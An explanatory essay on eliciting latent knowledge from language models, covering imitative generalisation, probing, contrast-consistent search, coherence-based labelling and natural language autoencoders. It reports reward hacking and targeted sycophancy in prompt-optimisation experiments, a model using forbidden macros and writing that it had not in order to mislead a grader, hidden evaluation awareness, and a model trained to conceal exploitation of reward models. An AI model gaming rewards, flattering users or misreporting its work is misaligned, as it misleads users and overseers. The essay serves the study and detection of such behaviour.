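In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues at ARC considered imitative generalisation as a natural answer to their worry that explaining what a predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it. People would adopt the best picture of the world that a search could find with the same amount of computation as training the predictor, instead of doing science faster. The researchers call this even more speculative than debate or amplification, and argue that it would still fail in the worst case if all the technical problems were solved.

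Their counterexample is that the picture that best predicts the video may leave out things people care about, such as the diamond and the robber. They had hoped that the owner of the SmartVault could learn how transistors behave and keep her ordinary ideas of both. If the best picture contains neither, she could use it to predict every frame and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

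In a simple mismatch, the predictor would represent the world entirely as atoms. Christiano and colleagues think such a clean mismatch is unlikely, and worry more about messy ones, in which the predictor's working parts don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. Somebody would then have to match those parts to diamonds and robbers, and a program that searched for the match in the obvious way might again find a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would believe. They are very unsure how much of the remaining problem this matching represents, and mention both 5% and 50%.

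The danger arises because, in the formula, *z*'s fit to the data depends only on how well it predicts recorded outcomes, whether or not it keeps familiar concepts. The lawyer's handbook helped her judge whether a contract served her client because it happened to explain lawsuits through bullying. Another handbook might predict lawsuits slightly better from a hundred numerical indices that mean nothing to her. With enough contracts in the archive, this second handbook would score higher, even though it wouldn't help her judge whether a contract served her client.

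### Keeping the lessons in a prompt

The closest thing to an experiment on imitative generalisation is *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). Biddulph and Carroll left the model's weights unchanged and used an iterative method called GEPA to improve its system prompt, the instructions it reads before every task. This stored what the model learned as plain English text.

1. A language model, the executor, attempts many tasks using the current prompt, and a reward function scores the attempts.
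2. A second language model, the optimiser, reads the attempts and scores and writes a better prompt.
3. The program keeps the prompts that earn the most reward and repeats the process.

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings with deliberately flawed rewards to test whether the prompts would reveal reward hacking.

| Setting | Task | Behaviour that the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint |
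| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond to users with mistaken or speculative ideas, given notes on how far each has trusted AI before | Agreeing with the users who trust AI |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, then criticise the result | Insisting that the links are all sound |

They compared the optimised prompts with models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A large majority of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hack. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning, and this was true in all three settings.

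The sycophancy prompts were surprisingly frank. One told the executor to check whether the user normally consulted professionals. If so, the executor was to attribute the user's suspicions to stress or coincidence. If the user followed AI advice without question, the executor was to confirm the suspicions and bring in covert surveillance and quantum mechanics. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated the two kinds of user differently.

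A prompt is also easy to edit. When another language model deleted the instructions that described hacking, the flawed reward fell, hacking became rarer, and performance improved on the measure the researchers cared about. Each run produces a single prompt, so a person could edit it carefully.

In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll think that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in words, which would make this shortfall a small, measured example of the knowledge that worried Christiano. The search could equally have missed better prompts, because GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones. When the optimiser was given examples of a trained model's work, its prompts improved and closed part of the gap, even if the examples left out the model's reasoning. This is some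 evidence that the search was partly responsible, since it had missed lessons that could be put into words. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap a better search would close.

One reader saw big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no other empirical work on it. The prompt corresponds to *z*, and the executor using the prompt corresponds to people using *z* to make predictions. But only the reward guided the search, with no human judgement of what was plausible. People or models judged the prompt only once it was finished. The experiment therefore doesn't test the lesson of the husky example, that a human prior will pick out the explanation that still works when the cases change. No published experiment seems to test it.

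Unlike a human reader, the executor can also respond to a prompt in ways that the wording doesn't explain. In a few cases, deleting the description of a hack left remnants that still caused some hacking. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor endorse users' delusions. Describing the executor as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy answers from a fake script more often. And if the executor already hacked without encouragement, the prompt didn't have to mention the hack. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, where the executor often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation.

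A prompt can work even when it is completely unreadable. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes strings of apparent nonsense that affect a language model much like ordinary prompts do. The researchers tried to make the strings more intelligible by penalising unnatural text and by allowing only common English words, but neither change made the strings' effects more like those of the original prompts. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt, and they don't expect a language model that writes prompts to produce one unless somebody trains it to do so.

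Imitative generalisation could have the same problem in its second step, where the program tests most candidates on models of human judgement instead of on people. A long enough search might find a text that those models rate as plausible and informative but that a person would find meaningless. Barnes's instruction to keep collecting human judgements on the current *z* is a precaution against this, but it adds work to a search that already has to compete with gradient descent.

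## Drawing out knowledge without an explanation

Imitative generalisation is meant to put a model's knowledge into a form that people can read. A less ambitious remedy is to leave the knowledge in the model and look for a signal that makes the model report it. With this remedy, the lawyer would learn that a contract is likely to fail her client, but not why. In the SmartVault case, the direct translator is meant to do this, and researchers have tried several ways of building something like it since 2022.

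### Measuring what a model leaves out of its answers

The remedy is useful only if models represent answers that they don't give. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another model grade them all.

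They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question and answer).

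One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Google's Gemma model would write them put three pairs in the correct order, and ranking them by its probability of writing "True" put five in the correct order. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although Gemma had never written "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

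The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

So the gap is real, at least for ordinary facts in small models, but exploiting it helped only a little. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer. A better external score might also close some of the gap. And the facts came from a public database, whereas Christiano worried most about knowledge that nobody had written down.

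### Looking for something that behaves like truth

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions with known answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents *contrast-consistent search*, a method that trains without any labels, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation trains on poor ones.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and record the model's activations for each.
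2. Subtract the average activation for the "yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Fit a probe that gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, making this loss as small as possible:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. Truth has both properties, and Burns and colleagues thought that few other features of a model's activations would. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

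A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can do as well on this loss as a probe for truth. For example, suppose a property h is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss without containing any information about truth.

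The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film reviews that contrast-consistent search could sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and attributed a random opinion to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

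That second result is a small version of the SmartVault's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from its simulation of what someone else believes.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a whole set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. If the model sees every label except one, it should be able to guess the missing one with confidence. The score is

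U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance. The penalty for contradictions stops the search from giving every item the same label. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Developers then train the model on the finished labels.

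| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherent labels | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

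The blog posts are the most relevant to Christiano's argument. People guessed the blogger's gender correctly about 60% of the time, far less often than the model did. A good guess probably depends on many slight differences in style, which the model could use without anyone having to put them into words. The researchers could check the guesses only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. The first assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

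They then built a task to make the method fail, in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method can draw out only concepts already prominent in the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, which also covers debate. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour that, taken together, is likely under the pretrained model. This helps when the right concept is also the most natural one for the model. In the lawyer's case, "serves the client" competes with "would satisfy a busy lawyer", and labels based on the second idea could be just as coherent.

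### Three tests with less convenient data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the independent research programme MATS argue that the usual benchmarks make drawing out a model's knowledge without supervision look easier than it is (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). In most benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. For each of these conditions, the researchers built datasets that don't meet it.

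They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes, and a method similar to coherence maximisation that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which trains a probe on simple labelled statements (here, which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that it will work on harder questions. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

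The methods can pick up prominent features other than truth. The researchers gave the model two solutions to a maths problem and said that a professor favoured one of them, which they had picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because a professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

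*Unbalanced examples.* A company looking for sabotage will have many safe examples and very few malicious ones. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some from an AI agent that was secretly installing mock malware. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75. It had an advantage because it never used the unbalanced examples, and it scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

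*Questions without an answer.* The researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences among the maths scores. This share would be 50% if the political scores had the same average and spread as the maths scores, and 90% if they had the same average but a third of the spread. Every method without access to correct labels stayed below 60%, even though some were good at the maths. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that the method of feeding labels back ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

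Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better in two ways. The first was to train a probe on both easy labelled questions and the consistency loss, so that the easy questions would rule out irrelevant features. The second was to combine up to 256 different probes, in case one of them tracked the truth. Some combinations tracked the facts instead of the politics, but the approach failed on a set of online comments, where the combined probes detected toxicity when the prompt was about sexual content. No technique was reliable on all three challenges.

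Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning methods, which gave Wen and colleagues their best results, or models that deliberately resist elicitation. Larger models may also represent truth more prominently than the ones in this study.

### Ancient Greek homework

This kind of failure can happen even when the model isn't deceptive and the subject isn't obscure. In April 2026, someone learning Ancient Greek found that Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank exercise from early in a textbook. In a post titled *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, the learner invited readers to get a perfect answer out of the model without using any knowledge of Greek.

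The problem was accents, which change with the neighbouring words. The acute accent on the last vowel of *Hellēnikós* ("Greek"), for example, becomes grave when another word follows. Claude made some of these changes and missed others. It seemed to know the rules, because it got every accent right when the organiser translated the passage into English and had Claude translate it back.

The organiser received just over 20 submissions, and according to the later *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most entrants told Claude to check its work, or generated many answers and had it choose the best. These methods seemed to the organiser to work worse on average than simply giving Claude the exercise. Claude hardly ever identified the accents as something to check, and entrants who knew no Greek couldn't suggest it. An overseer who splits a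 question into parts has the same difficulty when she doesn't know what to ask about.

About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise in one attempt when allowed to reason first. The organiser guessed that Opus 4.7 was more capable in general and perhaps split Greek text into more convenient pieces, but a reader who compared the two models found that they split the Greek almost identically. Some hidden knowledge may therefore become accessible as models improve. But only people who knew the right accents could tell that Opus 4.6 had failed and Opus 4.7 had succeeded.

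### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers one question, which someone has to think of beforehand. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer any plain-language question about the model's activations. These oracles matched or beat other interpretability methods at finding what researchers had hidden in a model.

Activation oracles can be hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that they invent things and give vague answers. An oracle may also recover the original text from the activations and work out its answer from that, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show what the model itself had concluded. And if an oracle doesn't mention something, the activations may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation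 represents from what an oracle can put into words.

The strongest results of 2026 come from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Unlike oracles, which learn from questions about activations that researchers can already answer, these autoencoders don't need such questions.

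1. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The description has to contain the information needed for the reconstruction, much as the notes in imitative generalisation have to contain the information needed for the predictions. Training doesn't reward the verbaliser for sounding plausible, which removes one of the incentives behind the instrumental policy. The verbaliser could still have developed a private code, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions.

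In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid using macros (stored shortcuts in a program). It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. Its written output included no reason for this, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader.

To find out whether such readings are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several kinds of evidence.

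- *They looked for the cause.* An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had decided the user's first language was Russian, and the researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
- *They changed the reading and watched the model.* Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to make the reward a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. It then gave odd numbers much more often. This was a fragile toy case, and a similar edit to a rhyme worked only about half the time.
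- *They changed what the model should believe.* Descriptions mentioned being tested in 4% of ordinary coding sessions but in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in its output. The rate generally fell when the researchers made a test more realistic.
- *They planted a secret.* They used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and conceal it. AI investigators with access to the descriptions could identify this motive without seeing the training data.

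This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information about a model's internal state, but they also contain many false details. Given a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that was not in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true.

Weak cues may be especially hard to recover this way. The descriptions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Describing a cue that barely changes an activation adds almost nothing to the verbaliser's reward, even if a thousand such cues together determine the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may hold some information in a form it can't express in language.

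### When nobody has the answers

The rules for trusting a description came from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked this way, and the researchers say their tests for evaluation awareness show only whether it rises or falls.

Methods that train without labels have still relied on known answers for other choices. The loss in contrast-consistent search doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. They also outlined a way to decide without labels. Canavan and colleagues did much the same, and they chose which layer of the model to read by checking where the method worked best on maths problems with known solutions.

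The lawyer could test a probe against old lawsuits in the same way, but she could not test whether it detects that a contract serves her client. A probe that had learned only to detect lawsuits, or what lawyers tend to approve, might also pass the lawsuit test. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the expected difficulties but have known answers. A method that fails these tests is unsafe to rely on, but one that passes could still fail on a difficulty that nobody thought to include, and its users would have no labels with which to detect the failure.
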